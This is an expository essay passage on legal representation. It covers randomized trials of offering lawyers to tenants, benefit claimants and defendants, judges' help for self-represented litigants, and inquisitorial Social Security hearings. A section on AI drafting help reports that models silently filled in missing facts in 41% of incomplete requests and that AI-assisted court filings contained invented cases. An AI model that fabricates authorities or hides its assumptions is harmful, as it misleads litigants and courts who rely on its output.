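The practice sessions provide a partial answer, because the children who had them kept more of their correct answers but no more of their wrong ones. The objection is also stronger against some restrictions than others. A rule against double negatives does very little harm to an innocent defendant, since confusion makes truthful witnesses look unreliable too. A rule that stopped the lawyer from suggesting that the witness was wrong, or from holding back a piece of evidence until the witness had committed to a story, would do much more harm. As a compromise, some proposals for American campus hearings on sexual assault would have the accused submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the ones most likely to shed light on the case, but the accused would then depend on the examiner to recognise why a question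 mattered.

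## Randomized trials of offering a lawyer

To measure how much all of a lawyer's work matters, not just questioning witnesses, researchers have randomly chosen which people in real disputes are offered a lawyer. Random assignment makes the two groups' cases equal in merit on average, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the offer. These trials are the best measure of how much real decisions depend on representation, but they cannot show which decisions were correct.

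### Why comparing people with and without lawyers misleads

A simpler method is to use court files to compare how often people win with and without lawyers. Dozens of studies have done this, but Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, argue that almost none of them can be trusted. People who manage to find a lawyer are probably more persistent and articulate than those who don't, and would do better at a hearing even without one. Lawyers who are paid only if they win look for strong cases. Files of decided hearings also leave out every case that a lawyer settled or persuaded the client to drop.

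Other biases make lawyers look worse than they are. Seven studies of juvenile courts found that children with lawyers received harsher outcomes, even after allowing for the seriousness of the offence. This is probably because judges appointed lawyers mainly for children they already expected to lock up. Since nobody knows which bias is larger in a given court, readers cannot correct the published figures just by lowering them. Statistical adjustment would need a measure of persistence, which court files do not contain.

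### The offer of a lawyer and the use of one

Researchers can randomize who is offered a lawyer, but they cannot make people accept one or stop them from finding one elsewhere. The effect of an offer therefore differs from the effect of using a lawyer. In a hypothetical trial, 100 tenants receive an offer and 100 do not. Each group contains three kinds of people.

| Kind of tenant | Number in each group | Chance of winning without a lawyer | Chance of winning with a lawyer |
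|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a lawyer whatever happens | 10 | – | 90% |
| Uses a lawyer only if offered one | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Never uses a lawyer | 40 | 20% | – |

In the group with the offer, 52 tenants win (9 + 35 + 8), compared with 37 in the other group (9 + 20 + 8), so the offer raises the win rate by 15 percentage points. It also raises the use of lawyers by 50 points, from 10% to 60%. Using a lawyer therefore raises the win rate by 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 points for the tenants whose choice depended on the offer. This calculation, a simple case of instrumental variables, assumes that the offer changes results only by changing who has a lawyer.

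Comparing all the tenants who had lawyers with all those who did not would considerably overstate the effect of having a lawyer. Tenants with lawyers won 76% of the time and those without won 28%, but more than a third of that 48-point gap comes from differences in the kind of people who end up with lawyers.

A legal aid office deciding whether to continue a programme needs to know the effect of offering a lawyer. The effect of using one is more relevant to unequal advocacy, but estimating it requires more assumptions.

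### Eviction trials

In the early 1990s, by one estimate, 98% of landlords in New York City's housing court had lawyers, compared with 12% of tenants. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial that recruited poor tenants from the queue at the clerk's office in Manhattan's housing court. A legal aid lawyer first checked that each tenant faced eviction and could benefit from help, and only then received a numbered envelope showing whether the tenant would be offered a lawyer. Half of the 268 tenants in the trial received an offer.

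The court entered judgment against about 32% of the tenants offered a lawyer and 52% of the others. Those offered a lawyer also failed to appear less often (16% compared with 28%) and obtained more agreements for repairs and reduced rent. Their cases took longer (about 111 days compared with 82) but were less than half as likely to need further motions after judgment.

Only 56% of the tenants in the offer group got a lawyer, because the organisers had first planned to give the simpler cases advice or a paralegal's help. In the comparison group, 4% found their own lawyer. Seron and colleagues estimate that using a lawyer cut the share of tenants with judgments against them from 51% to 22%. Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in use, as in the invented trial, would give a larger reduction, of about 38 points. Greiner and Pattanayak were unsure whether to trust the published estimate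 of the effect of using a lawyer, but considered the effect of the offer reliable.

Most of these lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms who knew little housing law and handled one or two cases each, under close supervision. The legal aid staff thought the lawyers helped by working out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiating time to pay, pressing the welfare agency for money, and getting the rent reduced when the landlord had failed to make repairs. A rent reduction would have saved the tenant with the boiler, and a judge who investigated could also have reduced the rent, though a judge is unlikely to press a welfare agency for money.

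Seron and colleagues describe the benefit as "independent of the merits of the case". Random assignment balanced the merits across the two groups, but it doesn't show whether the extra tenants who won deserved to. Some may have had a good defence that nobody would otherwise have raised, and others may have escaped a judgment the landlord was entitled to.

Two later trials in Massachusetts were harder tests of full representation because tenants in the comparison groups also received some legal help. In a District Court, a staff lawyer helped nearly all the tenants prepare their answer to the landlord's claim and their requests for evidence. The trial then randomly selected some tenants to be offered full representation. Those tenants did better, and the offer did not add to the court's workload, according to a summary by LegalAidResearch. In a Housing Court, the comparison group was referred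 to a lawyer for the day, who helps tenants at the courthouse on the day of their hearing. In that trial, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found no statistically significant evidence that an offer of full representation affected who kept the home or how much money changed hands.

The courts worked differently. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy report in *Randomized Evaluation* that the Housing Court sent the parties straight to a housing specialist for "mediation". Specialists predicted how cases would end, pushed hard for settlements, and also investigated. If mediation failed, which was rare, the judge urged the parties to settle. But the lawyers differed too. In the District Court trial, the legal aid office sought out tenants early and its lawyers were aggressive. The poverty research centre J-PAL adds that the Housing Court's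 lawyer-for-the-day programme may have been strong, which would have left full representation with less to improve.

A much larger trial in Memphis, Tennessee, offered full representation to 307 tenants and gave 833 others only a little information about their rights. In *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, Caspi and Rafkin (2024) estimate that using a lawyer reduced eviction judgments within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%, and roughly halved the average sum tenants were ordered to pay.

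Lawyers had been helping tenants get money for overdue rent from an emergency fund, which closed halfway through the trial. Afterwards, the estimated reduction in judgments fell from about 37 points to 8, and the 8 points could have been chance. Lawyers still prevented judgments in the first 30 days. The fund's closure was not randomized, so something else might have changed at the same time, but Caspi and Rafkin looked for other changes and found none. Greiner discussed the result with them in Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026). The result suggests that most of the lawyers' lasting benefit came from connecting tenants to money, and relatively little from arguing their cases better.

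Tenants still valued lawyers highly. After the fund had closed, Caspi and Rafkin gave 227 tenants real choices between a lawyer and cash. The tenants, whose income averaged about $1,400 a month, wanted an average of $691 to give up the lawyer, about twice what one cost. Asked why, 63% said a lawyer would reduce stress, 56% said a lawyer could help negotiate, and only 39% thought a lawyer could fight the eviction in court.

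New York later began offering free lawyers to low-income tenants citywide in stages, which allowed a comparison without a randomized trial. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* uses records from 2016 to 2019 and finds that tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes and owed less money. Caspi and Rafkin point out that such comparisons can mislead if landlords in areas still waiting for the programme change their behaviour in advance. Still, the result agrees with the original Manhattan trial and comes from a much larger programme.

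### Unemployment appeals

The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by law students under faculty supervision, represents people in the Boston area claiming unemployment benefits. It had more requests than it could handle, so between 2008 and 2010 it let Greiner and Pattanayak decide at random which callers it would offer to represent. Of 207 claimants, 78 received an offer. The Bureau gave the other 129 the names of organisations that might help.

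Claimants with an offer won 76% of their appeals, and those without won 72%. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16, though some mild statistical modelling lowers the upper limit to 9. But the offer clearly caused delay. The average time between the first interview and a decision rose from about 37 days to 53. Delay had helped some tenants in New York, who at least stayed in their homes meanwhile, but it hurts claimants waiting for money. About a third of the Bureau's clients had been wrongly refused benefits at first and would have that decision reversed. For them, the offer may have meant a longer wait for the same result.

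An earlier study of the same appeals system, comparing claimants with and without representatives, reported that representation raised the chance of winning by 19 to 24 percentage points. The contrast shows how misleading such comparisons can be, although the earlier study counted only claimants who attended a hearing and measured the effect of having a representative rather than being offered one.

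### Divorces, young offenders and murder

The largest effect of an offer came in a trial where the court had almost nothing to decide. *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021) followed 311 poor people in Philadelphia who wanted a divorce, most of whom had no property to divide. After three years, 46% of those assigned to a free lawyer had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of those who received minimal help. Harvard Law School's *Too Poor to Divorce* reports that 54% of those assigned to a lawyer had a divorce case on record, compared with 14% of the comparison group. The obstacles were paperwork, limited opening hours, compulsory waiting periods and sometimes the need for a typewriter.

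The oldest of these trials offered lawyers to some of the young people accused of offences in two American cities, which the researchers called Gotham and Zenith. Greiner and Pattanayak report that the offer made no visible difference in Gotham. In Zenith, the court found 40% of those offered a lawyer delinquent, compared with 56% of the others.

These trials all compare having a lawyer with having less help or none, but murder cases in Philadelphia allow a comparison between two kinds of lawyer. According to beSpacific's *Innocence Project*, every fifth case goes to the city's public defenders and the rest go to court-appointed private lawyers. This is as good as random as long as nobody can manipulate the order of the cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19% compared with the appointed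 lawyers, which would lower a 50% conviction rate to about 40%. Public defenders also reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

This comparison is the closest real evidence on unequal advocacy between qualified lawyers, and it shows large effects in murder cases. The number of charges on which defendants were found guilty did not differ, so the defenders may often have won a conviction on a lesser charge rather than an acquittal. It cannot separate the lawyers' skill from their pay, support staff or working methods.

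### Does a lawyer matter less when the adjudicator asks the questions?

If an official already does an advocate's work, adding an advocate should change little. The unemployment appeals fit this prediction well. A claims adjuster had collected documents from both sides before the hearing. At the hearings that Greiner and Pattanayak watched, the adjudicator questioned every witness first and then let the parties ask questions. Some adjudicators didn't read a lawyer's written argument until they had drafted their decision, because they feared confusing it with the evidence. The Massachusetts Housing Court fits too, since specialists investigated there and full representation also made no clear difference.

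Greiner and Pattanayak think this explanation plausible, but they suspect that who called the Bureau matters more. Claimants in the comparison group who appealed against a refusal won 65% of the time, compared with 47% statewide. The callers may have been unusually capable or may have had unusually good cases. In Manhattan, a lawyer had screened the tenants for cases in which representation could help. Differences in case selection could therefore produce a large effect in one trial and a small one in the other, even if the judges behaved identically.

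In the unemployment trial, probably about 39% of the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, while over 90% of those with an offer had one. The offer therefore raised representation by only about 50 percentage points, so a ten-point benefit from using a representative would have appeared as a gain of about five points, roughly what the trial found. But outside help does not fully explain why some offers had an effect and others did not. In the juvenile trials, the offer had a clear effect in Zenith, where 39% of the comparison group found lawyers, but not in Gotham, where only 11% did.

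The strength of the opponent might also matter. Landlords in Manhattan nearly always had lawyers, whereas employers did not always send one to an unemployment hearing. The Bureau's students sometimes had the claimant ask for the employer's file, because a request from the students might prompt the employer to bring a lawyer. A claimant facing an unprepared employer needs less help than a tenant facing an eviction specialist. But this explanation does not hold in general, because lawyers in the divorce study made a very large difference to people who had little to dispute.

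Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the different results. The offer improved outcomes by 20 percentage points in the Manhattan trial and about 5 in the unemployment appeals trial. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives this 15-point difference a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true effects may not differ at all. Greiner and Pattanayak prefer an estimate with a narrower margin of error, which would make the difference more convincing. The two Massachusetts eviction trials had fewer than 200 cases each, so chance may also partly explain why their results differed.

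The Manhattan trial is some evidence against the idea that active judges make lawyers unnecessary. Its organisers sent every case to three judges known for their fairness and their willingness to help tenants without lawyers, and the offer of a lawyer still had a large effect. But a kind judge who explains the procedure does less than an official who collects the evidence, so the trial tests helpfulness more than inquisitorial procedure.

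An active adjudicator can at most replace the work a lawyer does once a case is being heard. A judge cannot help a tenant who never comes to court, and the Manhattan lawyers' clients were more likely to come. A judge also cannot file a divorce petition for someone who has no typewriter. In Memphis, the lawyers seem to have helped mainly by finding a fund that could pay the rent. The hypothesis is most believable for hearings like the unemployment appeals, where the claimant has already filed, the questions are fairly simple and an official has gathered the papers.

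None of these trials randomized the judge's role. Greiner and Pattanayak hoped that later trials would cover both inquisitorial and adversarial hearings, but a comparison between courts would also reflect their other differences. A direct test would randomly assign hearings in one court to a judge who leads the questioning or one who leaves it to the parties, then offer lawyers to half the people in each group. If active judging replaces advocacy, the offer should help less in front of active judges. For example, if the offer improved results by 20 percentage points with passive judges and 10 with active ones, the trial would need more than 3,000 hearings to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, nearly three times as many cases as in Memphis.

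## How far common-law judges may help a party without a lawyer

At the Massachusetts unemployment hearings, the adjudicator questioned every witness before the parties did. Most common-law judges would hesitate to go that far, even though many litigants now appear before them without a lawyer. Lou and Shin report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one self-represented litigant.

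Judges hesitate to help a party without a lawyer because of party presentation, the principle that courts decide cases on the issues and evidence the parties put before them. One reason for the principle is fairness to the opponent. Miller (2023) cites a federal appeals court's worry that a party could lose on an argument it had no chance to answer. If a landlord's lawyer comes to court to prove unpaid rent and the judge starts asking about the heating, the lawyer may feel that the judge is acting as the tenant's advocate. But if the judge keeps quiet, the tenant may lose a case she should win.

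If the judge raises a defence that the tenant has missed, a short adjournment would give the landlord's lawyer time to answer it, so surprise alone is a poor reason for the judge to stay silent. A harder objection to answer is that the judge is looking for the tenant's defences but not for breaches of the lease that the landlord has missed, such as letting a cousin sleep on the sofa.

### Five kinds of help

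The table lists the main kinds of help from the least intrusive to the most.

| Help from the judge | In the tenant's case | How courts treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining procedure | Telling her when she may speak and that she may question the caretaker | Most American states' ethics rules allow it |
| Reading papers generously | Treating her letter about the cold flat as a defence | Common, and American courts may relabel a document to fit its substance |
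| Asking clarifying questions | Asking when she spoke to the caretaker | English judges may clear up a point that the parties left obscure |
| Raising a missed point | Asking whether the landlord knew about the boiler, when she has not used it as a defence | Disputed, since courts normally decide only what the parties raise |
| Calling evidence | Summoning the caretaker when neither side has called him | The English Court of Appeal ruled it out for civil judges in 1957 |

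The mildest kinds of help, such as telling a tenant when to speak, do the least for her if she doesn't know what to say. A well-chosen question can do more. A judge who asks why she stopped paying rent in December is only clarifying her evidence, but she will probably mention the broken boiler in reply.

### When English judges go too far

The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's *Jones v. National Coal Board* (1957). A widow sued the Board after her husband, a miner, died in a roof fall. The trial judge took over much of the questioning of the Board's witnesses, protected them during cross-examination and cut short questions about stronger roof supports. Both sides complained that he had kept them from putting their cases properly. The Court accepted that he meant well but ordered a new trial. Lord Denning wrote that a judge is more than an umpire and must try to find the truth,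 but should question witnesses only to clear up points that had been overlooked or left obscure.

Some of the Court's reasons assume that both sides have competent lawyers. The Court objected that a judge who interrupts a cross-examination gives the witness time to think and throws the lawyer off a planned line of questions, but the tenant has no such plan to disrupt. However, the Court also worried that a judge who examines witnesses may appear to favour one side, and that risk is greater when only one side needs help.

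An active judge can also make things worse for the weaker party. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz and others* (2020), a Polish-born man represented himself in a suit over a newspaper article. English was not his first language, as Martin (2020) notes in *Bullying, threatening and animus*. The UK Supreme Court found that the trial judge had "harassed and intimidated" him, appended 25 examples of the judge's conduct to its decision, and ordered a full retrial, even though long stretches of the hearing were beyond criticism. Litigation Futures' *"Hostile" judge harassed litigant in person, Supreme Court rules* (2020) quotes the Court's view that this "surely would never have occurred" if he had had a lawyer. The Court wants judges to temper their conduct because people without lawyers are unlikely to withstand pressure from a judge.

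How a judge intervenes seems to matter as well as how much. In another case, the judge was courteous and wanted to be sure that a witness under cross-examination understood the questions, but once pointed him to where he might find an answer. Legal Futures reports in *Judge inappropriately interrupted cross-examination, CA rules* that the Court of Appeal thought the judge had interrupted too often, but added that excessive interventions do not necessarily make a trial unfair.

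In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), the majority of the UK Supreme Court accepted that judges may make allowances for self-represented litigants when managing a case, but would not usually let them meet a lower standard of compliance with the rules. Barton, who had no lawyer, had emailed his claim form to his opponent's solicitors just before it expired, without asking whether they accepted service by email. The court held by three votes to two that this did not count as valid service.

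In *Pintea v Johns* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada was more generous. A judge had found a self-represented man in contempt for missing case management meetings. The Court restored his claim because his opponents had not proved that he knew about the orders to attend. It also endorsed a statement of principles under which judges should make sure self-represented people know their procedural options. The two decisions are compatible, since the Englishman could have looked up the rule on email, whereas the Canadian may never have heard about the meetings. But that distinction doesn't settle the case of a tenant who doesn't know she has a defence.

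### Safeguards in place of a lawyer

The US Supreme Court's *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) shows what can happen when a judge asks too little. Michael Turner owed $5,728.76 in child support, and a South Carolina court could jail him only if he was able to pay. Neither he nor the child's mother had a lawyer. When the judge asked if he had anything to say, Turner talked about his drug use, his broken back and his application for disability benefits, and asked for another chance. The judge asked no follow-up questions and sentenced him to twelve months without deciding whether he could pay.

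The Supreme Court held that Turner had no automatic right to a lawyer, since the other parent had none. It reasoned that a lawyer for one side only could delay payments to a family in need and make the hearing less fair overall. But the state then had to protect him in some other way. The Court described four safeguards:

- notice that his ability to pay was the critical question
- a form to collect information about his finances
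- a chance to respond to questions and statements about them at the hearing
- an explicit finding that he was able to pay.

Turner had received neither a lawyer nor safeguards like these, so jailing him violated his right to due process.

The notice and the form raise the decisive point with everyone before the hearing, so the judge doesn't have to single out one party for help. An eviction court could ask every tenant on a standard form whether the landlord had failed to make repairs. The tenant would no longer need to know that the broken boiler was a defence, though she would still need evidence that the landlord knew about it. *Turner* is less helpful to her because her opponent, unlike the one in that case, has a lawyer. The Court did not decide what fairness requires when the state is claiming the money, or when a case is so complex that only a trained advocate could represent the person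 fairly.

### Points that nobody raised

More recently, the US Supreme Court has reversed several appeals courts for deciding cases on points that the parties had not raised. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), an immigration consultant had charged clients for applications that she knew could not get them legal residence. On her appeal, the judges invited three outside organisations to argue that the law she had broken threatened other people's free speech, a point her lawyer had never raised. They gave the organisations twenty minutes and her lawyer ten, then struck down the law on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court unanimously set the decision aside, even though the parties had been free to respond to the new argument in writing. Giving the parties a chance to respond is therefore not always enough to justify a court's raising a new point.

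In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a juror in a murder trial had visited the crime scene on his own. Jeremiah Sweeney argued only that his trial lawyer should have had the other jurors questioned about it. An appeals court instead granted a new trial because of combined failures by the juror, the judge and the lawyer. The US Supreme Court reversed because Sweeney had never made that claim and the state had no chance to answer it. It reversed the same appeals court again in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges*, issued with its *Order List* (2026) of 26 May. This time it described party presentation as a principle that distinguishes adversarial from inquisitorial justice.

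None of these decisions settles what a trial judge may do for the tenant. Sineneng-Smith and Sweeney both had lawyers, and the third case involved a professional association. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the Court assumed that people with competent lawyers know what is best for them. It also called the principle "supple, not ironclad", and noted that when courts have departed from it in criminal cases, they have usually done so to protect self-represented litigants. A cautious judge might still take the reversals as a warning. Critics doubt how firm the principle is. Little, in *Party presentation*, asks whether it is a mysterious new rule, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the Supreme Court itself has not consistently followed it.

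For most American trial judges, the ethics rules are a more direct guide. In 2010 the American Bar Association added a comment to its model code allowing judges to make "reasonable accommodations" so that self-represented litigants can have a fair hearing. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022) found similar wording in 29 states. Another 11 encouraged specific kinds of help, 11 were silent, and no state required judges to help. The total of 51 presumably includes the District of Columbia.

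Appeals do little to fill this gap. California's official summary of its case law advises judges that appeals courts will always uphold adjustments that do not prejudice the opponent's right to a decision on the facts and the law, and will usually uphold a refusal to adjust. A judge therefore runs little risk of reversal whether they do nothing for the tenant or help her carefully.

### What judges do in practice

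The law leaves so much to individual judges that they are likely to differ. For *Active Judging and Access to Justice*, Carpenter (2018) interviewed judges who heard unemployment appeals in a District of Columbia administrative court, where the rules permitted and encouraged active judging. All of them were willing to adjust procedures for people without lawyers, but they disagreed about how far to explain the law and how actively to draw out the facts. This was partly because they had different views of a judge's role and of what the burden of proof allowed. They disagreed despite having the same appellate decisions, federal guidance and advice from colleagues.

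Carpenter and three colleagues later observed judges and found much less variation. They chose hearings on protective orders, which courts issue against people accused of abuse or stalking, because the law on them is similar across the country. They watched 11 judges in three places for about 200 hours and took verbatim notes on 357 hearings in which at least one person had no lawyer. One court system was a national leader in helping people without lawyers. It trained its judges to help them, and its case law sometimes required judges to question witnesses so that all the material facts came out. Another gave its judges no such training or guidance.

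The researchers expected the trained judges to help more, but found no meaningful difference. In every court they studied, judges gave a short speech to the whole courtroom at the start of a session, so latecomers missed it, and rarely explained much after that. They used legal jargon, often refused to answer questions and sometimes criticised people for asking them. They tightly controlled the evidence and seldom let people tell their stories in their own way.

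The judges asked questions, but relied heavily on the petition to choose them. Charities had helped many petitioners prepare their petitions. Defendants had no comparable help and could respond only at the hearing. An advantage gained before the hearing could therefore shape the judge's questions. The landlord's lawyer could benefit in the same way from a judge who works through the claim line by line.

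The two studies may differ because the administrative court expected its judges to be active, or because people describe their own work too favourably. In the later study, some judges told interviewers that fairness guided them but refused to answer basic questions in court. Observation is therefore better evidence of how much help people receive, although 11 judges and one type of case are a small sample. The researchers also did not measure whether the judges reached the right decisions. Other courts may do better. Statz's *It Is Here We Are Loved* examines active judging in seven tribal and state courts in the rural upper Midwest, where lawyers are scarce, and considers how judges' attachment to the place affects how they treat litigants.

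Carpenter and colleagues attribute the lack of help to uncertainty about ethics, crowded schedules and the assistance petitioners had already received. They conclude that reform will fail without formal legal requirements, regular feedback to judges and lighter caseloads. One of them, Jessica Steinberg, has proposed making courts responsible for raising possible claims and developing the facts, as in social security disability hearings. But the judges with the partial duty to ask questions behaved much like the others. A duty may therefore change little unless judges have time to fulfil it and somebody checks that they do. Few people without lawyers appeal, so appeals rarely provide that check in these courts.

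### Drafting a claim, with and without AI

A litigant has usually had to put the case in writing before a judge can ask anything. In a New Zealand experiment by Bridgette Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022), which Lou and Shin summarise, lay people and trained lawyers used a mock online court to draft claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting legally relevant details, and sometimes included them without a clear purpose or in a confusing way. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the lay claims lower on average, though there were exceptions in both directions.

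Because the facts stayed the same, the strength of the cases cannot explain the difference in quality. But the judges rated the drafting and did not decide the disputes, so the experiment does not measure how much the drafting would affect a decision. A judge might work out what a muddled claim means, especially after asking a few questions. Everyone in the experiment was also given the facts, whereas a real tenant has to work out which of her own facts are worth mentioning.

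An AI chatbot could help her do that by asking why she stopped paying, then telling her that the boiler is a defence and that she can request the repair log. She would then raise the defence herself, and the judge could consider it without taking a more active role.

Lou and Shin doubt that high scores on legal tests show AI can do this. The usual tests give a model a clear question in which a lawyer has already picked out the relevant facts. People without lawyers bury important facts in long stories, leave them out or start from mistaken ideas about the law. The tenant, for example, might ask only whether her landlord can evict her for owing three months' rent. In a small experiment, Lou and Shin altered multiple-choice questions from law exams to imitate two such faults, and three models did worse. In a 2025 study they cite, models given incomplete requests filled in missing details without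 saying so 41% of the time. Another study that year found that training models to reason better made them worse at declining to answer when they lacked information.

Newer models may handle incomplete questions better, and exam questions are only a rough substitute for conversations in which a model can ask for more information. Courts have nevertheless received AI-assisted filings with invented cases from people without lawyers, and law firms were still making the same mistake in April 2026. A lawyer is better able to catch such errors and knows which facts to give the model. Lou and Shin therefore think AI could widen the gap between the parties even if it helps both of them. Whether it would do so in the tenant's case depends on how much it could help the landlord's lawyer, who already knew how to win a case about unpaid rent. It could give the tenant a defence.

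## Benefit hearings in which the adjudicator must develop the record

Some American judges already have to look for evidence that the people in front of them have not offered. When the Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits, that person can ask for a hearing before one of the agency's administrative law judges. Nobody appears for the agency to oppose the claim. The judge must develop the record, which means seeking out the relevant evidence both for and against the claim.

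These hearings bring inquisitorial procedure into a common-law country on a large scale. Dubin reports in *Why Carr v. Saul Should Signal the End of Common Law Issue Exhaustion* that the agency held nearly 800,000 of them in 2019 with about 1,500 judges, or some 500 per judge. About 40% of claimants had no attorney, though some may have had a non-attorney representative.

### A disability claim step by step

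A state agency makes the first decision and reconsiders it on request. The Social Security Administration's federal regulation *Responsibility for evidence* requires the claimant to prove the disability and disclose all relevant evidence they know of, even if it hurts the claim. Frankel wanted a similar rule for lawyers in ordinary trials. Before refusing a claim, the agency must try to collect the claimant's medical records for at least the twelve months before the application. It writes to each doctor or hospital and, if no records arrive, writes once more 10 to 20 days after the first letter. It can also pay for a doctor to examine the claimant.

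Sending two letters to a clinic is a limited investigation. If the clinic ignores both, someone has to call, and a representative is more likely to do that than a sick claimant acting alone. According to LSNC's *Responsibility for developing written evidence in Social Security hearings*, a legal aid summary of the agency's policy, the claimant still has primary responsibility for providing evidence at the hearing.

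The decision-maker works through five questions in order:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Is the medical condition severe? If not, the claim fails.
3. Is the condition as serious as one on the agency's list of disabling conditions? If so, the claimant wins.
4. Can the claimant still do a previous job? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do other work that exists in significant numbers, given their age, education and experience? If not, the claimant wins.

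On the last question, the agency has to produce evidence that such work exists. The judge therefore often calls a vocational expert, who knows what different jobs demand. After questioning the claimant, the judge describes an imaginary person with the claimant's limitations and asks the expert which jobs that person could do.

The expert's answer depends on how the judge describes the claimant's limitations. Suppose a claimant has a bad back and numb hands, and the judge mentions only the back. The expert may suggest sorting small parts at a bench, which the claimant could not do. A lawyer would ask the expert about the hands, but a claimant without a lawyer may not notice that the judge left them out.

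A judge who fails to ask the necessary questions breaches a legal duty. In *Kane v. Heckler*, the U.S. Court of Appeals wrote that the judge's function is not "merely to sit and listen" and that a judge who doesn't develop the facts cannot make an informed decision. A federal court can send such a case back to the agency, but it works mainly from the written record, which does not show what an unasked question would have revealed. Dubin notes that hearings often last less than half an hour. His examples, including one ten-minute hearing, come from lawsuits decided between 1986 and 1993, so they may not be typical.

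### Losing a point by not raising it

Appeals courts usually refuse to consider a point that nobody raised at trial. If they applied this rule to benefit claims, a claimant could lose the chance to raise a point on appeal because the judge had overlooked it.

Juatassa Sims, who had joint disease and carpal tunnel syndrome, argued in court that the administrative law judge should have ordered a medical examination and had left several of her ailments out of the questions to the vocational expert. The court of appeals refused to consider either argument because her lawyer had not raised them in a letter to the Appeals Council, the agency's last stage of review. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Sims v. Apfel* (2000).

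The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority reasoned that the hearings are inquisitorial and the judge has to develop the arguments for both sides, so it makes little sense to penalise a claimant for leaving out an argument. Justice O'Connor supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the agency had never warned claimants they might lose arguments they didn't raise. The agency's appeal form had three lines for explaining what was wrong with the decision.

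The ruling in *Sims* began helping other claimants later that month. A claimant argued before the Tenth Circuit (2000), a federal appeals court, that the agency should have presumed disability because of a condition on its list. The agency replied that the claimant had raised this argument too late, but the court held that, under *Sims*, the delay did not bar the argument.

*Sims* did not decide whether claimants must raise points at the hearing itself. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), six claimants argued for the first time in federal court that the agency had appointed their judges unconstitutionally. The U.S. Supreme Court let them do so, partly because the hearings are inquisitorial and partly because the judges had no power to fix the problem. But it added in a footnote that "the scales might tip differently" for routine objections to individual decisions.

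Nearly all the points that claimants raise are routine objections, such as that a vocational expert was asked a faulty question. Within three months of *Carr*, a federal court in Nevada held that a claimant could not raise such objections to vocational evidence in court. Dubin argues that this misreads the Supreme Court's reasoning, because the hearing judge has the same duty to investigate whatever the objection is.

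The stricter rule has some merit. A judge can correct a bad question in a minute while the expert is still in the room, whereas a lawsuit and a second hearing take far longer. Without it, a lawyer might also hold back an objection in case the claim fails. But the rule would do the most harm to claimants without lawyers, who are the least likely to object in time, and so would bring back much of the advantage that the judge's duty is meant to remove. A court could apply it only to claimants with lawyers, but O'Connor thought it unwise to have different rules for the two groups.

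### One official for both sides

American courts have described the judge in these hearings as wearing three hats: judge, government representative who cross-examines the claimant, and adviser to the claimant. Pedro Perales challenged this arrangement before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971).

Perales hurt his back in 1965. A general practitioner who had seen him more than thirty times testified that he was permanently disabled and not faking. The state agency had paid for examinations by other doctors. An orthopaedic surgeon called him a "big physical healthy specimen" who was deliberately limiting his movements, and a specialist who tested his nerves and muscles suspected he was not trying. The hearing examiner, as these judges were then called, brought in a neutral medical adviser, who had never examined Perales but summarised the reports. The doctors who had written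 the reports did not testify, and Perales lost.

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the doctors' written reports could be enough to defeat Perales's claim. His lawyer could have asked for the doctors to be summoned for cross-examination but did not. The Court saw no reason to suspect the doctors of bias, and thought Perales had received expert opinion "on a scale beyond the reach of most persons". Justice Douglas, dissenting, considered cross-examination of doctors essential in such cases.

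A neutral investigation therefore gave Perales access to specialists he could hardly have paid for, and their findings led to the denial of his claim. The system worked as it should if the specialists were right, but if they were wrong, he needed someone who could challenge five medical reports. His lawyer missed the chance to do so, and a claimant without a lawyer may not know that the chance exists.

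Perales also argued that an official who gathers the evidence naturally leans towards it. The later experiments on judges and case files give this some support. The Court replied that the argument "assumes too much" and noted that examiners had reversed 44.2% of the state agencies' refusals that reached a hearing. This is good evidence that examiners did not simply defend the agency, but it doesn't show whether their decisions were correct or whether they gave too much weight to reports they had ordered themselves.

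### Ten dollars for a veteran's lawyer

The former Veterans' Administration, which paid benefits for disabilities caused by military service, had rules that were even more generous to claimants. A board with a medical, a legal and an occupational specialist decided each claim. It had to help the veteran develop the facts, and it generally requested service and medical records and ordered an examination. It also had to resolve reasonable doubts in the veteran's favour. Veterans' organisations provided trained representatives free of charge. But federal law limited a lawyer's fee to $10 a claim, so few veterans could find a lawyer.

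In *Walters v. National Association of Radiation Survivors* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit on what veterans could pay lawyers by six votes to three. Congress wanted veterans to keep their whole award, and the Court feared that lawyers would make a simple procedure slower and more combative. Once many claimants had lawyers, even a veteran with an obviously good claim might feel obliged to hire one. Such spending would resemble the waste in Parisi's model of litigation.

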